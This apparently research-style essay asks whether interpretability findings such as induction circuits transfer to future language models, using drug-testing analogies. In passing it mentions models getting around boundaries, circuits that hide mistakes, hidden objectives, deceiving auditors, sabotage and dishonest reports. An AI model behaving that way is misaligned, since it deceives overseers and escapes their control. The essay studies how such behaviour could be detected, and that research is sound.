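Comparing mechanisms to justify an extrapolation can make the extrapolation pointless. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example. In population A, X causes Z, and Z causes Y. Someone wants to know whether X also causes Y in population B. To confirm that B has the same mechanism, they must show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. Once they have shown this, they know that X causes Y in B and no longer need A. Researchers have to know the target before they can tell whether the model is a good guide to it, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*.

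In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott explains why it is a poor rule to assume that two systems are alike unless researchers know of a relevant difference. The less they know about a system, the fewer differences they will know of, so the rule lets them extrapolate most freely where they know least.

AI models can also change a great deal between releases. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reports Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than past models. A forecast that assumed no change would have been almost seven times the actual rate. The same assumption would have hidden an equally large change for the worse.

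LaFollette and Shanks think that animals that differ from humans can still suggest hypotheses. Findings about one network can likewise suggest hypotheses about another. If researchers find a circuit that helps one model hide its mistakes, they can look for it in the next model, though it may not be there. The third premise is therefore too strong for finished models, because researchers can test the hypothesis on them. A developer choosing a training method can't test it on a model that doesn't exist yet, so they need some idea of how likely it is to be true.

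### Why rats were a better guide than mice

Steel avoids the circle with *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the chain of causes in the system they can study. They then compare the two systems only at the stages where an important difference is likely to show, preferably a late stage that the whole effect must pass through. If the effect reaches that stage in both systems, any earlier differences have not blocked it.

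Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould on food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but mice are resistant. People exposed to aflatoxins also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes it too. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxins on people, so they needed to know whether humans respond to them more like rats or mice.

In simplified form, the poison acts in four stages:

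1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound.
2. Other enzymes make some of that compound harmless.
3. Some of the rest binds to DNA.
4. The damaged DNA mutates, which can lead to cancer.

Mice carry out the first stage even faster than rats, so it does not explain their resistance. The second stage differs greatly between the species. According to *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, one study found that mouse liver had 52 times as much of the protective enzyme activity as rat liver, and only 1.2% as much aflatoxin bound to DNA. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation* supports this explanation, reporting that disabling a single gene for a protective enzyme makes mice sensitive to the poison's effects on the liver. Human cells resembled rat cells in the later stages, so Steel concludes that rats were the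 better guide.

Trott questions this comparison because the human evidence came from cells in a dish, while much of the rat evidence came from living animals, so the setting might have affected the result. *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (2023) addresses this doubt by studying liver cells from all three species outside the body. The overall mix of breakdown products was "hardly comparable" between species. Rat cells seemed to carry out the main protective reaction about as well as mouse cells did, but much more of the poison bound to DNA in rat cells. The human cells' poor protection also made such binding more likely.

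The late stage was the most informative because it reflected everything before it. A researcher who required the whole process to match would have rejected both animals, while one who compared only the protective reaction in this experiment might have grouped rats with mice. The amount bound to DNA also reflected differences that researchers had not measured separately, such as how well the cells repaired the damage.

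Comparative process tracing has limits even in this case. Khosrowi notes that some people dispute that the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle. The method is also designed to show whether a cause matters in the target, not how much. It worked here because researchers already had human cells to study and records of people who had eaten aflatoxin.

### A late check on a language model

Researchers could apply the same steps to the induction circuit. Suppose they understand how it works in an old model. In the first stage, a previous-token head stores the pair "Anna Petrov". In the second, when "Anna" appears again, an induction head looks up the pair and raises the score for "Petrov".

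In a new model, researchers could start with the second stage. They could write a string of random tokens, repeat it, and record which tokens each attention head attends to. An induction head will attend from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time. The tokens are random so that grammar and general knowledge can't help the model predict the next one. The test needs only one run of the model for each string.

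If no head behaves this way, the new model lacks the circuit in its usual form. If one does, some earlier part must have recorded which tokens appeared together. That earlier part need not be a previous-token head, since Mamba does the same job with a different kind of component. The check therefore supports the claim that the new model looks up earlier phrases, but to show that switching off a previous-token head would stop the lookup, researchers would also have to check that earlier part.

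Researchers also need to know whether the whole effect passes through the induction head. In an invented example, the earlier mention raises the score for "Petrov" from 3 to 9 in both models. Switching off the induction head lowers the score to 3.5 in the old model, removing 5.5 of the 6 added points (92%). In the new model, the score falls only to 7, removing 2 points (33%). Most of the effect in the new model either passes through other parts of the model or survives because a backup takes over. A researcher who looked only at the head's attention would have missed this.

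But the last test measures the head's effect in the new model directly, so researchers no longer need the old model as evidence. When they have full access to a finished network, extrapolation does little more than help them decide where to look. Comparative process tracing is more useful when a direct test would be dangerous. For example, researchers would not let a model attack a real power grid to test whether it could sabotage one, but they could use a simulation to compare its internal activity with an older model's up to the point of action.

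None of this helps with a model that has not been trained, because it has no stages to compare. Khosrowi identifies this as a general limit of the method. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the task was to find the cause. Predicting what a new intervention will do is harder. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one district because people hung them over their beds. People in another district might use the nets for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, no statistics from that district can show what people would do with them.

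Khosrowi suggests studying the parts of the process that already exist. Researchers could test whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes, and ask residents how they would use a net. Similarly, before training a model, developers can check whether the planned training data contain many repeated names, which would make a circuit for copying names useful. They can also train small models on those data and see which circuits form. Results from small models provide evidence about a large model only if they hold as models grow, so the prediction still relies on some similarity between networks.

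### Nine networks out of nine

Even good evidence that a mechanism is universal can come from a small sample of networks. For example, previous-token heads formed in all nine seeds of each size of Pythia model that Trott tested.

Let p be the share of networks trained with the same recipe in which the mechanism fails to form. The chance of finding it in nine out of nine is (1 − p)⁹. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

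(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28.

Even if the mechanism failed to form in 28% of networks, researchers who examined nine networks would find it in all nine about 5% of the time. Larger samples give tighter limits on the failure rate.

| Networks examined, all with the mechanism | Highest failure rate left open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The 28% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. If we assume beforehand that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance that a tenth network lacks the mechanism is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Even 9% is high for a safeguard that works only if the mechanism is present. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by training hundreds of tiny networks, but no company will train 299 copies of its leading model to do so.

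The calculation also applies only to networks from the same population. Trott's nine seeds shared a design, training data and recipe within each size. A company's next model will probably differ from its last in some of these, and training more Pythia seeds would not show what those differences do. Trott chose such similar networks, reasoning that if researchers could not generalize even between them, they would have little hope elsewhere. Passing this minimum test does not show how far a finding extends.

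Researchers can be more confident that a mechanism will recur when they understand why it forms. Trott suggests that the best candidates deal directly with tokens and help with the task that training rewards. Induction heads fit this description because they continue repeated phrases, which helps a model predict the next token. They may also help with more abstract patterns, which would make them useful in more situations. This is a better reason to expect them in the next language model than the count of nine alone. A circuit for deceiving auditors is a less obvious candidate, since deception would help a model only under particular kinds of training.

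### Mechanisms that no earlier model had

Even perfect universality would leave a large gap in safety claims about future models. The next model could have every mechanism in today's models and also new ones, since a new ability may depend on a mechanism that no earlier network needed.

A drug trial shows how much harm an additional mechanism can do. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates certain white blood cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in humans and in the monkeys used to test the drug. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no harm in monkeys, and they suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. One proposed explanation is that the human cells behind the reaction have CD28, while the equivalent cells in monkeys do not. On this explanation,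 both species had the mechanism that researchers had studied, but humans had another that responded to the same drug.

If universality is true and the old model has a mechanism for refusing harmful requests, the next one will have it too. But universality doesn't imply that the next model will lack whatever the old one lacked, so the absence of a hidden objective in the old model doesn't show that the next one will have none. Many of the safety claims that people most want to make about future models are claims that something is absent.

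Disabling a familiar mechanism can also have a different effect in a new system. Compactin, an early cholesterol drug, blocks an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. It lowered blood cholesterol in dogs and monkeys but had almost no effect in rats, because their livers responded by making more of the enzyme. Language models can compensate similarly when researchers switch off one of their components. A developer who planned to make the next model safer by disabling a known circuit could find that the model had the circuit, but that other parts performed its function once it was disabled.

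### What varied models can add

Someone who accepts all this can still defend a weaker version of the argument from future models. Developers must choose training methods, usually without certainty about the results. If nothing recurred from one network to the next, research on existing models wouldn't help them choose. On this view, universality is valuable because it improves predictions, even though it can't guarantee that they are correct.

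The defender of a safety claim can also look for better evidence than more random seeds. Early in the twentieth century, researchers found that feeding rabbits cholesterol damaged their arteries. Others repeated the result in several species, although rats and dogs did not show the same damage. Nobody yet understood the disease well enough to compare its mechanism between animals and humans. But a result that appears in species with quite different bodies is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls this approach *robustness analysis* and stresses that researchers should also explain the exceptions, as they did when they discovered why compactin failed in rats.

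Finding induction in both a Transformer and a Mamba is more informative about a future model with a new design than finding it in another Pythia seed. If a circuit forms under one training method but not another, that failure can also be informative, because researchers can investigate why and ask which method the next model will use.

Knowing which mechanisms usually recur would also help researchers notice new ones, because they could identify the familiar parts of a new model quickly and spend more time on the rest. This is probably the best answer to the worry about new abilities, but it works only after training, when researchers could also examine the model without assuming universality. The benefit is saving time, which is valuable when a new model arrives every few months.

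The defender is right that developers need something to recur across models to make claims about one not yet trained, but it does not have to be a circuit. Suppose one training method leads to dishonest reports in small and large models of several designs, and another method does not. Developers would have good reason to avoid the first method even if each dishonest model used different circuits. Caramazza's assumption about healthy minds was stricter because he wanted to learn how everyone reads, not just whether they can. Finding a shared circuit would strengthen the case against the training method by helping to explain the pattern, particularly if researchers could show how the method produced it.

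How strong the evidence must be also depends on which mistake developers are trying to avoid. A committee can reject a drug on a reasonable suspicion of harm, but it normally needs much stronger evidence to declare the drug safe. Similarly, evidence from a few varied models could justify rejecting a training method, but it would not show that a model trained with the alternative method will be safe. Developers would still have to examine that model once it is trained.
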